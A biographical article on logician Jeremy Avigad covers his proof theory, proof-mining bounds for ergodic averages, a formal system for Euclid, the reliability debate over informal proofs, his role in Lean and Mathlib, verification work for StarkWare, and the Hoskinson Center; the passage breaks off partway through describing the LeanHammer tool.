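# Jeremy Avigad: His Work in Logic, Formal Mathematics and AI for Mathematics

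## Education, proof theory and the philosophy of mathematics

Jeremy Avigad (born 1968) is a logician and philosopher of mathematics, and a professor of philosophy and mathematical sciences at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He began as a specialist in the logical study of proofs, turned to proofs that a computer can check, and became an early collaborator on Lean, a program for writing and checking such proofs. He has also led two centers for computer-assisted mathematics at Carnegie Mellon. His work matters to AI because an AI system can produce a long mathematical argument that looks right but is wrong. A good defence is to write the argument in a language so exact that a program can check every step. Avigad has spent three decades working on what such languages can express and how to get ordinary mathematics into them.

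Avigad earned two degrees in mathematics, a bachelor's from Harvard in 1989 and a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 1995, according to a lecturer biography from the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (AMSI). The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Jeremy David Avigad* lists the set theorist Jack Silver as his advisor. He then took a three-year postdoctoral appointment at the University of Michigan but left after one year. During his first semester there, Carnegie Mellon's philosophy department advertised for a logician, and an acquaintance at the University of Wisconsin, where Avigad was giving a talk, told him to apply. Avigad recalls in Carnegie Mellon University's *Faculty Spotlight* that he answered, "Yeah, but it's a philosophy department!" and the acquaintance told him that they liked mathematicians there. Avigad applied in a hurry and started in 1996.

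The doubt was reasonable, since he had taken only a few philosophy courses as an undergraduate, one of them on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, and had sat in on another as a graduate student. He learned the rest of his philosophy from his own reading, which he began in high school. He likes to say that his first real philosophy courses were the ones he taught.

### Proofs as objects of study

An ordinary mathematical proof mixes prose with symbols and leaves most of the small steps to the reader. A formal proof includes every step, written in an exact symbolic language, and each step follows from stated axioms and rules. For example, a language might have a symbol 0, a symbol S for "the next number after", and two axioms, x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). In this language, 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(S(0)). To prove that 1 + 1 = 2, we rewrite S(0) + S(0) as S(S(0) + 0) by the second axiom, then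 as S(S(0)) by the first. A machine can check this proof because checking it doesn't require knowing what a number is. A proof assistant is a program that a person or an AI system uses to write a formal proof and have it checked.

A formal proof is also a definite, finite arrangement of symbols, so mathematicians can prove theorems about it, much as they do about numbers or triangles. The branch of logic that does this is called proof theory. Carnegie Mellon University's *Proof Theory* dates its introduction by the German mathematician David Hilbert to 1922. Hilbert was responding to a crisis in which careless reasoning about infinite sets had led to contradictions, and he wanted to keep the powerful new methods without risking contradictions. Under his program, mathematicians would first write down the axioms and rules of the infinitary methods. Then, using only elementary reasoning about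 finite arrangements of symbols, they would prove that no formal proof from those axioms could end in a contradiction.

Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Hilbert's program cannot work as planned. No reasonable theory of mathematics can prove its own consistency, so a small, safe part of mathematics cannot prove the consistency of the whole. Avigad, who describes himself as trained in the Hilbert tradition, thinks the program still succeeded on a broader reading. In an interview with Marshall, in *Philosophy, Maths, Logic and Computers*, he takes its aim to be modelling parts of mathematical reasoning with axioms and rules and finding out what each system can and cannot do, especially in the concrete, computational parts of the subject. His training left him with a preference for the rules of mathematical language over questions about what the symbols refer to, and he thinks of set theory, the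 usual foundation of mathematics, as "a rule book and style guide".

Avigad's early papers are in proof theory. In *Formalizing forcing arguments in subsystems of second-order arithmetic*, Avigad (1996) studied forcing, a technique that set theorists use to build new models of set theory, inside much weaker theories about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. In *Forcing in proof theory*, Avigad (2004) argued that the technique also belongs in Hilbert-style proof theory. He argued that it can be used, among other things, to interpret ordinary theories in constructive ones, where a proof that something exists must provide a way of finding it.

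### Getting a number out of a convergence proof

That interest in construction paid off in ordinary mathematics. Many theorems in analysis are about convergence: the terms of some sequence settle towards a limit. Anyone using such a theorem would like a rate as well, meaning a rule that takes a tolerance, say 0.1, and returns a point after which the terms never again differ by more than that. Sometimes no computer could follow any such rule. Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007), in *Local stability of ergodic averages*, worked out what one can compute instead. (Henry Towsner was then Avigad's doctoral student.)

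A much simpler kind of sequence has the same difficulty and the same way around it. A sequence a₀, a₁, a₂, … that never decreases and always stays between 0 and 1 must converge. But it may stay at 0 for a billion terms and then jump to 1, so no single rate of convergence holds for all such sequences. However, every such sequence is nearly constant over some run of five steps that starts no later than a₄₅. The first fifty steps can be divided into ten stretches, from 0 to 5, 5 to 10, and so on up to 45 to 50. If the sequence rose by more than 0.1 on every stretch, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible. So it rises by at most 0.1 on at least one stretch, though it may jump again afterwards.

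The stretches can get longer. For near-constancy from n to 2n, one can use the stretches 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. The tenth starts at 512, so some n no greater than 512 will do. In general, one picks a function K and asks for stability from n to K(n). The bound on n comes from applying K repeatedly, and it depends on K and the tolerance, not on the sequence.

Even when one knows exactly which sequence one has, it may be impossible to compute how fast it converges. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3, … and let aₙ be the sum of 1/2ⁱ over those of the first n programs that halt within n steps. Each term is, in principle, easy to compute. But a computable rate of convergence would make it possible to determine whether any given program i ever halts. One could use the rate to find a point after which the sequence rises by less than 1/2ⁱ, and if the sum does not include program i's term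 by then, the program never halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs.

Ergodic theory, where Avigad and colleagues found the same obstacle, studies systems that change step by step, and in particular the long-run averages of quantities measured along the way. The setting of their theorem is a Hilbert space, which is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, whose vectors have lengths and angles. An operator T acts on the space and never makes a vector longer. Starting from a vector f, the nth average is

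Aₙf = (f + Tf + T²f + … + Tⁿ⁻¹f) / n.

These averages converge by John von Neumann's mean ergodic theorem. Avigad and colleagues constructed a computable example in which the limit is not computable, so there is no computable rate of convergence either. They also showed that the only thing missing in such cases is a single number, the length of the limit, because one can compute a rate from T, f and that length. In an ergodic system, one that does not split into separate parts that never mix, the length is the absolute value of the average of f over the whole space, so one can compute a rate whenever the system and f are computable. A computable rate can still be slow, as Ulrich Krengel had already shown that ergodic averages can converge arbitrarily slowly.

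Their main result needs no such extra number. For every tolerance ε and every function K, there is an n such that all the averages from the nth to the K(n)th lie within ε of the nth, and one can write down a bound on n in advance. Surprisingly, the bound does not depend on the operator T, only on K and the ratio of the length of f to ε. Write ρ for that ratio, rounded up. If K grows like a power of n, the bound is 2^(2^(cρ² log log ρ)) for some constant c. If K grows exponentially, the bound is a tower of exponents whose height is of the order of ρ². These bounds are too large to be practical search limits, but they are of interest because they exist and hold uniformly.

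The proof uses the argument about ten stretches in a harder setting. A textbook proof of von Neumann's theorem splits f into a part h that T leaves unchanged and a part g that one can approximate by vectors of the form u − Tu. Averaging leaves h unchanged and reduces u − Tu to (u − Tⁿu)/n, which shrinks to zero. The uncomputable step is in the approximation of g, which comes from projecting f onto larger and larger subspaces. The lengths of those projections form a nondecreasing, bounded sequence, and the textbook proof takes its limit for granted. Avigad and colleagues replaced the limit with a counting argument. The lengths cannot keep rising by a fixed amount, so after a bounded number of attempts they must stay nearly constant for long enough, and by Pythagoras's theorem the projections then do too.

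Logicians call this sort of extraction proof mining. It goes back to Georg Kreisel, and Ulrich Kohlenbach developed many of its methods. A general theorem that Gerhardy and Kohlenbach had already proved predicts which quantities the bound can depend on. The bound gives a definite answer, in this case, to Hilbert's broader question of what concrete content an infinitary proof has. For averages taken point by point, older inequalities due to Errett Bishop and to Ivanov give bounds without proof mining, though of a different character. The kind of local stability in the theorem is now called metastability, as in the title of a follow-up paper, *Metastability in the Furstenberg-Zimmer tower* (2009).

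### Euclid's diagrams

Avigad has also applied the same tools to the history of mathematics. The first proposition of Euclid's *Elements* constructs an equilateral triangle on a line segment AB. Euclid draws a circle around A through B and a circle around B through A, and takes a point C where they cross. None of his postulates guarantees that they cross, but one sees in the diagram that they do. For a long time the usual view was that the proof has a gap, and Hilbert's axioms for geometry do not use diagrams at all. But mathematicians relied on the *Elements* for two thousand years and seldom disagreed about what it proved, which would be odd if inferences from the diagrams were arbitrary guesses.

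In *A formal system for Euclid's Elements* (2008), Avigad, Dean and Mumma argued that Euclid's readers followed definite but unwritten rules, and they wrote those rules down. (John Mumma, too, had been Avigad's doctoral student.) Their system, E, has separate rules for constructions, for inferences from a diagram, for comparing lengths, angles and areas, and for passing between diagrams and measurements. In E, one can infer that two circles meet if each passes through a point inside the other.

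The harder problem is generality, because a diagram shows one particular triangle while the theorem is about all triangles. A line may fall inside the drawn triangle but outside another, so a proof cannot rely on where it happened to fall. A formal system has to separate what follows from the construction from what is particular to the drawing. E is a model of Euclid's practice, and it shows that reasoning with diagrams can be as strict as reasoning with sentences, which undercuts the old verdict against diagrams. Even a good model, however, does not show that Greek geometers had these exact rules in mind.

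### How can informal proofs be reliable?

Almost no proof in the mathematical literature is formal, and Euclid's are an extreme case, yet logicians commonly explain correctness in terms of formal proof. Philosophers call this the standard view. *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad 2020) defends a version in which an informal statement is a theorem exactly when its formal counterpart has a formal proof, and if an informal proof is correct, "with enough work it can be turned into a formal derivation". Avigad points to experience with proof assistants, where people who start formalizing a theorem argue about how to do it and how long it will take. They do find mistakes in the published proof, but they regard them as slips, not as signs that a correct proof could not be formalized.

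Avigad thinks the view is essentially right but has a serious problem that its defenders had not addressed directly. Formal proofs are fragile, since one wrong step in a thousand makes the whole proof invalid. If a reader has a one percent chance of misjudging each step, the chance of judging all of them correctly is about 37 percent for a hundred steps, under 14 percent for two hundred and under 2 percent for four hundred. A journal article gives the reader less information than a full formal proof would, which ought to make mistakes more likely. Yet mathematicians plainly get most of their mathematics right.

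The arithmetic is based on the assumption that a proof is a long string in which errors occur independently and any error invalidates the whole. Avigad answers that informal proofs have structure, and that mathematicians build them, as engineers build bridges, to survive small faults. He compares judging a proof to judging a novel. Someone who has read *Pride and Prejudice* can speak reliably about the characters' motives without knowing how many times the letter "p" occurs.

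He describes three general strategies. Mathematicians reduce the information a reader has to handle, open proofs to criticism so that any error will be obvious, and keep several routes to the same conclusion. Redundancy helps because three independent arguments, each with a 25 percent chance of failing, all fail less than 2 percent of the time.

Avigad then considers how some familiar habits of mathematicians affect reliability. One is drawing analogies. Every whole number other than zero factors into primes in essentially one way, and so does every nonzero Gaussian integer (a number a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1). A reader who knows the proof for whole numbers need only check the places where the two cases differ. Generalizing can also help, because a stronger claim, though more likely to be false, invites readers to find a counterexample. Knowing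 many examples helps mathematicians catch mistakes quickly. Anyone who knows that there are groups where the order of multiplication matters will question the claim that (ab)ⁿ always equals aⁿbⁿ. Mathematicians also prove the same theorem in different ways, and have published more than two hundred proofs of the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about square numbers and remainders. Modularity, the habit of breaking arguments into lemmas with clear statements, helps with all of these. Here Avigad draws on his historical work with Rebecca Morris on Dirichlet's theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions, where they traced many of the advantages of later proofs to greater modularity.

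The list convincingly explains why informal proofs rarely go badly wrong, but it less clearly supports the standard view. Larvor (2022), in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, points out that the strategies all concern informal proofs, so someone who thinks formal proofs have nothing to do with correctness could adopt the whole list. Larvor admits that such a critic must still explain what correctness is. Avigad had already pressed this point, arguing that if rigor and formalization are independent, it is a mystery why rigorous proofs keep turning out to be formalizable.

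A newer objection concerns the word "counterpart". In *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, DeDeo and Duede (2026) ask what makes a formal proof the formal version of one particular argument. On what they call the thin reading, an informal proof is correct as long as some formal proof of the theorem exists. Formalization would then establish the theorem without showing that the informal argument is sound. They give a faulty proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest, multiply all the numbers up to N, and add one. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so it is prime, and it is larger than N. The inference to primality fails in general, since for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. Lean contains a correct proof of the theorem, but this argument is still faulty.

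So DeDeo and Duede think the standard view needs a thick reading, on which the formal proof must represent the theorem adequately and also track the steps of the original argument. Either condition can fail. In an early formalization of quadratic reciprocity, no number satisfied the definition of "prime", so the checked theorem was vacuous. Tracking is hard to judge because Lean proofs rely heavily on tactics, general-purpose routines that search for the next steps, and people often cannot make sense of what a tactic produces. Formalizers compensate by stating many more intermediate claims, which a reader can check one at a time. One recent paper has seventeen labelled results, and its Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations. In practice people look for shared structure, for evidence that someone wrote the formal proof by following the informal one, and for cases where one version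 helps to explain the other. DeDeo and Duede conclude that correspondence is a matter of accumulating evidence, so the standard view does not provide the deductive certainty it seemed to offer.

Avigad can answer much of this criticism from his own paper. He never promised certainty; he calls mathematicians' judgments fallible and asks how they can still be reliable. He recommends redundancy, and several independent signs that an informal proof corresponds to a formal one provide it, even if each is weak alone. He and his critics cite the same philosopher, William Wimsatt, on robustness. On his account, it counts in an argument's favour that it can lead to many different formal proofs. He also doesn't require the formal proof to follow the informal one even roughly line by line. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical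 Proof*, report that he finds even "translated" too strong a word, because producing the formal proof may involve filling gaps and correcting errors.

That latitude creates a problem, as the faulty proof about primes shows. The bad step is easy to repair. If no prime is larger than N, then any composite number has a prime factor no larger than N. The constructed number has none, so under that assumption it would be prime. The argument could therefore be called either a correct proof with a gap or a wrong proof that is close to a correct one. Avigad's test is whether mathematicians would view the fix as minor. That seems right as a description of how referees behave, but the test leaves the decision to informal judgment, which the critics said it depended on all along.

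Weatherall and Wolfson go further. They think logicians designed formal systems to fit the proofs mathematicians already accepted, so formalizability is a result of good mathematics rather than an explanation of it. They are partly answering a different question, since they ask what makes proofs valuable and Avigad asks what makes them correct. He had argued that the two questions are connected, because the features that help people understand a proof are largely the ones that let them judge it reliably.

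The dispute has become more practical since 2020. In February 2026, AI tools from the company Math, Inc. unexpectedly completed a human team's Lean formalization of Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. A proof assistant checks such a proof the same way it checks one written by hand. But DeDeo and Duede warn that there is weaker evidence that the formal proof follows the original argument, because perhaps no one worked through that argument step by step to produce it.

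## From the prime number theorem to Lean

Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began at Microsoft Research in 2013. The complete Lean file below defines what it means for a whole number to be even and proves that the sum of two even numbers is even.

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem isEven_add (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
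  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a number n as even if there is some k with n = 2k. `Nat` is the type of whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and `Prop` is the type of statements. The theorem comes next, with its name, two numbers m and n, and two assumptions, labelled `hm` and `hn`, that m and n are even. The conclusion, that m + n is even, comes just before `:=`.

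The word `by` marks the start of a list of tactics. The first `obtain` unpacks the assumption that m is even into a number a and the fact, labelled `ha`, that m = 2a. The second does the same for n, giving b and `hb`. In the last line the user supplies a + b as the number whose double is m + n. That leaves m + n = 2(a + b) to prove, and `omega`, a tactic for simple arithmetic on whole numbers, proves it from `ha` and `hb`. While the user types, a side window shows the known facts and the current goal. If the user writes a * b instead of a + b, `omega` fails with an error message. The user can also type `sorry` in place of a missing step and fill it in later.

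Lean uses several programs to turn this text into a checked proof. As Avigad explains in *Foundations* (2021), a parser reads the text and an elaborator fills in what the user left out, such as the fact that k must be a whole number because n is. The tactics then build a formal proof, and the kernel checks it. Tactics can be long and complicated, but nobody has to trust them, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof that a faulty tactic produces. The kernel can be small. *The Lean Theorem Prover (system description)* (2015), by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, describes a version of Lean whose kernel had about 6,700 lines of code. Other people can also write independent checkers as a second test.

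The kernel cannot detect a wrong definition, such as the definition of "prime" that made the early quadratic reciprocity theorem vacuous. If the first line above had 1 * k instead of 2 * k, Lean would accept a proof that 3 is even. So someone still has to read the definitions and the theorem's statement, though not the proof.

### The prime number theorem

Avigad learned to use Isabelle, an older proof assistant developed in Cambridge and Munich, in 2002. In March 2003 he decided to formalize the prime number theorem. Let π(n) be the number of primes up to n. The theorem is that π(n)·ln(n)/n tends to 1 as n grows, where ln is the natural logarithm. There are 78,498 primes up to 1,000,000, and ln(1,000,000) is about 13.816, so the ratio there is about 1.084. At a billion it is still about 1.054. Gauss and Legendre conjectured the theorem from calculations around 1800, and Hadamard and de la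 Vallée Poussin proved it independently in 1896. Avigad, Donnelly and colleagues (2006), in *A formally verified proof of the prime number theorem*, give the version that Avigad verified on September 6, 2004:

```
(λx. pi x * ln (real x) / (real x)) ----> 1
```

Here `λx` introduces a function of x, `real` converts a whole number into a real number, and the arrow means "tends to".

The proofs of 1896 use complex analysis (the calculus of functions of complex numbers), and Isabelle's library had very little of it. So Avigad, Kevin Donnelly, David Gray and Paul Raff chose Atle Selberg's 1948 proof, which is called "elementary" because it avoids complex analysis. The proof uses the function ψ(x), the sum of ln p over all prime powers pᵏ up to x. For example, ψ(10) = 3 ln 2 + 2 ln 3 + ln 5 + ln 7, or about 7.83. The prime number theorem is equivalent to the claim that ψ(x)/x tends to 1, so one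 has to show that the error ψ(x) − x becomes small compared with x.

Suppose the error is at most ax once x is large enough. Selberg's formula, which relates a sum over prime powers to a sum over products of two prime powers, can be used to improve this bound to (a − ka³)x, where the constant k is the same in every round. Repeating this brings a as close to zero as one likes. The values of a cannot level off at a positive number, because each further round would still lower them by a nearly fixed amount.

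The formalization and its supporting libraries came to 673 pages, or roughly 30,000 lines. About 65 of those pages were number theory that Isabelle already had, and another 50 or so covered topics that the proof didn't use. The time spent is harder to estimate, since this was a side project for everyone. Donnelly and Raff each worked half-time for a summer and part-time during the academic year. Gray worked a few hours a week one summer before returning to a thesis in ethics. Avigad wrote most of his share while working half-time in the summer of 2004, and by the end he could formalize about a page of the textbook per day.

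The last five pages of the textbook proof turned into 89 pages in Isabelle. That was unusually bad (two and a half pages turning into 13 was more typical), and the main cause was inequalities. At one point Avigad had to show that

(1 + ε/(3(C + 3)))·n < Kx,

given that n is at most Kx/2, C is positive and ε lies between 0 and 1. A reader sees that the bracket is less than 2 and moves on. In Isabelle, Avigad had to establish which quantities were positive and then cite, by name, the rules for adding, multiplying and dividing inequalities. Formulas that mixed whole numbers, integers and real numbers needed explicit conversions, because the whole number 2 and the real number 2 are different objects there.

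Gaps in the library led to some odd detours. The proof needs the fact that ln(1 + x) is close to x when x is small, a routine piece of calculus that the library lacked. Avigad and his colleagues derived it from facts about exponentials. For x between 0 and 1/2, exp(x) is at most 1 + x + x², and exp(x²) is at least 1 + x². Dividing the first by the second shows that exp(x − x²) is at most (1 + x + x²)/(1 + x²), which is at most 1 + x. So ln(1 + x) is at least x − x². It is also at most x, so it differs from x by at most x².

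Avigad thought the biggest obstacle was the gap between what mathematicians find obvious and what a proof assistant could verify automatically. He was still sure that formal verification would become commonplace, and he and the logician Harvey Friedman began studying how to automate inequalities like the one above. Libraries soon grew enough to support the older proofs, and John Harrison published a formalization of an analytic proof in 2009, as *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) records.

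Avigad took part in two other large projects. With fourteen others, he co-wrote the 2013 paper on the odd order theorem, which Georges Gonthier's team formalized in the proof assistant Coq. The theorem is that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning that it can be built up from commutative groups. Avigad also formalized the central limit theorem in Isabelle with Johannes Hölzl and Luke Serafini. This theorem explains why sums of many independent random quantities tend to follow a bell curve. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) dates the project to 2014.

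### The beginnings of Lean

Isabelle's usual logic is simple type theory. Every expression has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from reals to reals", but a type cannot depend on a number. Lean uses dependent type theory, which allows such types. For every positive whole number n, for instance, Lean has a type `ZMod n` of integers modulo n. `ZMod 12` is arithmetic on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. One can prove a theorem about rings, which are systems with addition and multiplication, and then apply it to `ZMod n` with n left as a variable. This is impossible in simple type theory, which has no type `ZMod n` for variable n. Avigad once complained that "you can cry and scream and tear your hair out" and the system still won't allow it, a remark de Moura (2025) quotes in *The Making of Lean* when explaining Lean's design. In Lean, statements are types too. In the example at the start,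 `IsEven m` is a type that depends on m, and a proof that m is even is an object of that type. The kernel therefore checks a proof by checking that an expression has the right type.

De Moura had previously built Z3, a program that automatically determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied. Companies used it to find bugs in software, but its proofs were opaque, and proofs that relied on it could be unstable. With Lean he wanted to combine that sort of automation with a proof assistant. He and Soonho Kong, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, began writing code in the fall of 2013. Avigad, who had known de Moura since 2007, became the first user within a few months.

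Avigad managed to prove in Lean 0.1 that there are infinitely many primes, but the system did not yet have inductive types, which one defines by listing the ways of building their members. (A whole number, for example, is either 0 or the successor of a whole number.) Without them, even building certain kinds of pairs was, by de Moura's account, a disaster, and de Moura started again. In the summer of 2014 Avigad spent a month visiting Microsoft Research, where he and the others began a library. Avigad, Kong and de Moura then wrote lecture notes for a course at Carnegie Mellon as it went along, under the title *Theorem Proving in Lean*. The mathematician Thomas Hales attended every lecture, and de Moura counts his enthusiasm as Lean's first win. Avigad later co-wrote two more textbooks, *Logic and Proof*, with Robert Lewis and Floris van Doorn, and *Mathematics in Lean*, with Patrick Massot.

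The first paper about Lean was rejected, and one reviewer asked why anyone needed another proof assistant. The system description by de Moura, Kong, Avigad, van Doorn and Jakob von Raumer appeared in 2015 and won the Skolem Award, a test-of-time prize, in 2025.

Avigad seems best described as an early collaborator on Lean. Some web pages call him a co-creator, but if that means he designed the system, the record does not support it. De Moura and Kong wrote the first code, and de Moura recalls being the only person who worked full-time on Lean even during the development of its third version. De Moura thanks Avigad for his friendship, for being the first user, and for feedback, advocacy and encouragement. Avigad was more than a user, though. He helped to start the library and to write the first textbook, and Lean FRO, the organization that now develops the system, lists him among past members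 of the development team. He also brought in people. In 2015, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), he took on a visiting master's student, Sebastian Ullrich, who went on to develop Lean 4 with de Moura.

The library grew first at Carnegie Mellon, then online as more people joined. In 2017 it became a separate project, Mathlib. Anyone can propose an addition, and teams of reviewers and maintainers oversee what goes in. By November 2024 Mathlib had more than 80,000 definitions and 160,000 theorems, as Avigad, Commelin and colleagues report in *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* (2024).

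### Is formalization worth the effort?

In *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, Avigad (2023) lists eighteen ways in which formalization and related technology can help mathematicians. The most obvious is checking proofs. Thomas Bloom solved a problem of Erdős and Graham by proving that every set of whole numbers with positive density has a finite subset whose members' reciprocals add up to 1, as 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 does. Within a few months, while the paper was still under review, Bloom and Bhavik Mehta had verified the proof in Lean. Formalization also exposes mistakes. Hales's team corrected hundreds of small errors while formalizing his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres.

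Another advantage of a formal proof is that one can experiment with it. *Anatomy of a Formal Proof* gives an example about eigenvectors, the nonzero vectors that a linear map only rescales. It first proves that two eigenvectors with different scaling factors are linearly independent, taking the scalars from a field, where one can divide. The proof never uses division, so the paper then tries a ring instead. Lean reports an error at a step that relies on scalars commuting, and then at one that relies on a nonzero scalar times a nonzero vector being nonzero. Once those two assumptions are added, the original proof works unchanged. Similarly, when someone strengthens a theorem in a library, software can flag later results across the library that no longer need one of their assumptions, which nobody could do by hand for fifty years of journal papers.

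Avigad also argues that formalization leads to new insights. His best example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which volunteers took up Peter Scholze's challenge to formalize a difficult theorem that he and Dustin Clausen had proved. Johan Commelin found a simple, explicit replacement for one of the proof's most abstract ingredients, and Scholze wrote that he had learned "What actually makes the proof work!" Avigad acknowledges the objection that people come to understand any mathematics better if they spend enough time on it, but he answers that formalization gives them a reason to spend the time.

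The main objection to formalization is the time it takes. A mathematician who already believes a proof may see little point in making it ten times longer, and correctness may not be what worries mathematicians most. At a 2023 meeting, Avigad asked three prominent mathematicians about the main challenges facing their subject. Akshay Venkatesh and Emily Riehl were concerned about the volume of literature, and only Sophie Morel named correctness as a primary concern. Avigad concedes that formalization "can be a pain in the neck" and that most cutting-edge mathematics was out of reach in 2023.

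He replies in part that formal libraries help with the literature too. Massot and Kyle Miller have built a prototype that turns a Lean proof into readable English and lets the reader click on any step to see its justification. Libraries also reduce the work of formalization. The prime number theorem team had to prove many elementary facts themselves, but once such facts are in Mathlib, nobody has to prove them again.

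By 2026 AI had weakened the objection much further. AI systems were writing long formal proofs, including part of the sphere-packing formalization. Lean FRO's news for July 2026 includes a proof that Erdős was wrong about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The proof, produced by AI with people guiding it, is 1.2 million lines long, about forty times the length of the prime number theorem project. Tau Ceti, a collection of AI-written mathematics that builds on Mathlib, launched the same month. People set its goals, and AI reviewers look for faults.

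Making formal proofs easy to produce strengthens some of Avigad's eighteen points more than others. A checked proof is just as certain if an AI wrote it, and people can search it or weaken its assumptions in the same way. But Scholze's insights came out of months of work by people who had to think through every step. If an AI does that work, someone still has to study the result to learn anything from it. People also still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, which takes expertise even when producing the proof takes almost no effort.

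### Verification for StarkWare

Mistakes in software can be expensive too, and Avigad has used Lean to check part of a system made by the blockchain company StarkWare. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers maintain, and having all of them rerun every program that affects it would be wasteful. With StarkWare's system, one party runs the program and publishes a short certificate, which the others can check quickly. The certificate is strong evidence that this party has tables of numbers satisfying certain polynomial equations. StarkWare's engineers choose the equations so that any solution corresponds to a correct run of the program. As a toy example, the equations x₂ = x₁² and x₃ = x₂² force x₃ to be the fourth power of x₁. If the engineers forgot the second equation, x₃ could be anything, and a dishonest party could obtain a valid certificate for a false result.

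*A Verified Algebraic Representation of Cairo Program Execution* (Avigad, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) proved in Lean that the equations in StarkWare's original system had no such holes. If the tables satisfy the equations, there is a run of the program with the agreed start, end and memory contents. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) proved the corresponding theorem for S-two, a faster and much more complicated successor. S-two calculates modulo 2³¹ − 1, but the programs it certifies use numbers modulo 2²⁵¹ + 17·2¹⁹² + 1, so the engineers split each large number into 28 pieces of nine bits. Some numbers then have two representations. For instance, 0 and the large modulus are split into different pieces but represent the same number. The equations have to allow for this, and the Lean proof had to confirm that they do.

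The theorem does not cover the whole system. In 2021 Avigad and his colleagues treated the cryptography behind the certificates as a black box. For S-two they also verified the method by which different tables share values, showing that only a small fraction of the random choices it uses could let a false claim through. The theorem still assumes that the rest of the cryptography and some bookkeeping code are correct, and that the two moduli are prime. It does not guarantee that an honest party can always produce a certificate, or that a program does what its author wanted, though the team has separately verified several library functions.

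The new proof also has a weakness that the earlier one lacked. In 2021 the equations in Lean came directly from the software that generated the code for checking certificates. S-two's equations were too numerous and irregular for this, so the team rewrote the relevant parts of StarkWare's code in Lean, and readers have to trust that the rewriting was faithful. The team still found problems while S-two was being designed. In one place the equations did not do enough to keep numbers within their proper range. The security margin of the value-sharing method was also too small, and StarkWare's engineers changed the design to increase it.

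## The Hoskinson Center and ICARM

In September 2021 the entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson gave Carnegie Mellon $20 million to set up a center for formal mathematics, led by Avigad. Hoskinson had helped found the blockchain platform Ethereum and later founded another, Cardano. He hoped to make formal mathematics "a core educational tool", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Receives $20 Million to Establish Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics* (2021). The university promised to make Lean usable for newcomers with little background or computing power.

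The Hoskinson Center's *About Us* lists five aims: teaching, mathematical research with formal methods, online libraries and search tools, applications in computer science and engineering, and the use of automated reasoning and machine learning in mathematics. The endowment pays for doctoral students, postdoctoral fellows, undergraduate researchers, visitors and meetings. It also provides build servers, computers that recheck the Mathlib library when someone proposes a change.

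Two other faculty members work with Avigad at the center. Marijn Heule works on automated reasoning, in which programs use logical rules to search for proofs or solutions, and Sean Welleck works on neural AI, which learns from data. In August 2025 the Hoskinson Center's *People* page also listed two research fellows, Mario Carneiro and Tomáš Skřivan, and six doctoral students.

Several of the center's results concern proofs that rely on enormous computer searches. Keller's conjecture is that if equal cubes fill space without gaps or overlaps, two of them must share an entire face. It is true in up to seven dimensions and false in eight or more. Heule and others settled the last open case, dimension seven, with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The solver's answer is only about the formula, so someone has to prove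 that the formula captures the question about cubes. The first step is to turn that question into one about graphs, networks of points and links. Joshua Clune, one of the center's first doctoral students, formally verified this step, as the Hoskinson Center's *Past Events* records. In 2024 Bernardo Subercaseaux, Heule and four colleagues did similar work on another theorem that needed a solver, which states that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include six that form a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside. Clune also worked on a verified program that checks the proofs solvers produce, and Amazon Web Services was soon using it.

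Gabriel Ebner, the center's first postdoctoral researcher, left within six months to work on Lean at Microsoft Research. Zhangir Azerbayev, then an undergraduate at Yale, visited for two months in the summer of 2022. He and Edward Ayers, a postdoctoral fellow, built a tool that used OpenAI's Codex model to translate between English and Lean. Heule and Welleck have ordinary university posts, so some of this research would probably have happened without the gift. The money probably made the most difference to students and visitors.

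### A hammer for Lean

Lean users often have to name the facts behind obvious steps, as Avigad once did in Isabelle, and their library has hundreds of thousands of them. A hammer is a tool that fills in such steps. It selects facts that might help, translates them and the goal into the language of an outside prover, and, if the prover succeeds, rebuilds the proof inside the proof assistant. Isabelle has had a hammer, Sledgehammer, for about two decades. Lean had no general-purpose one until *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) introduced LeanHammer. Avigad, Welleck and Albert Jiang of Mistral AI supervised the work.

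One of their examples is about greatest common divisors. For positive whole numbers, it is the fact that gcd(x, y) = y exactly when y divides x. For instance, gcd(12, 4) = 4, and 4 divides 12. (Mathlib's version covers more general number systems, where the two sides need only be equal up to a factor such as −1.) LeanHammer proves it in four steps:

1. A neural network called LeanPremise ranks the facts available at that point in the library and returns the top 32.
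2. Aesop, a Lean tool that searches for proofs by trying out rules, splits "exactly when" into its two directions.
3. For the first direction, suppose that gcd(x, y) = y. A translator called Lean-auto sends the goal and the top 16 facts to Zipperposition, an outside prover. Zipperposition finds a proof that needs only two of them: gcd(x, y) divides x, and equal numbers divide the same things. A Lean tool called Duper then uses those two facts to find a proof of its own.
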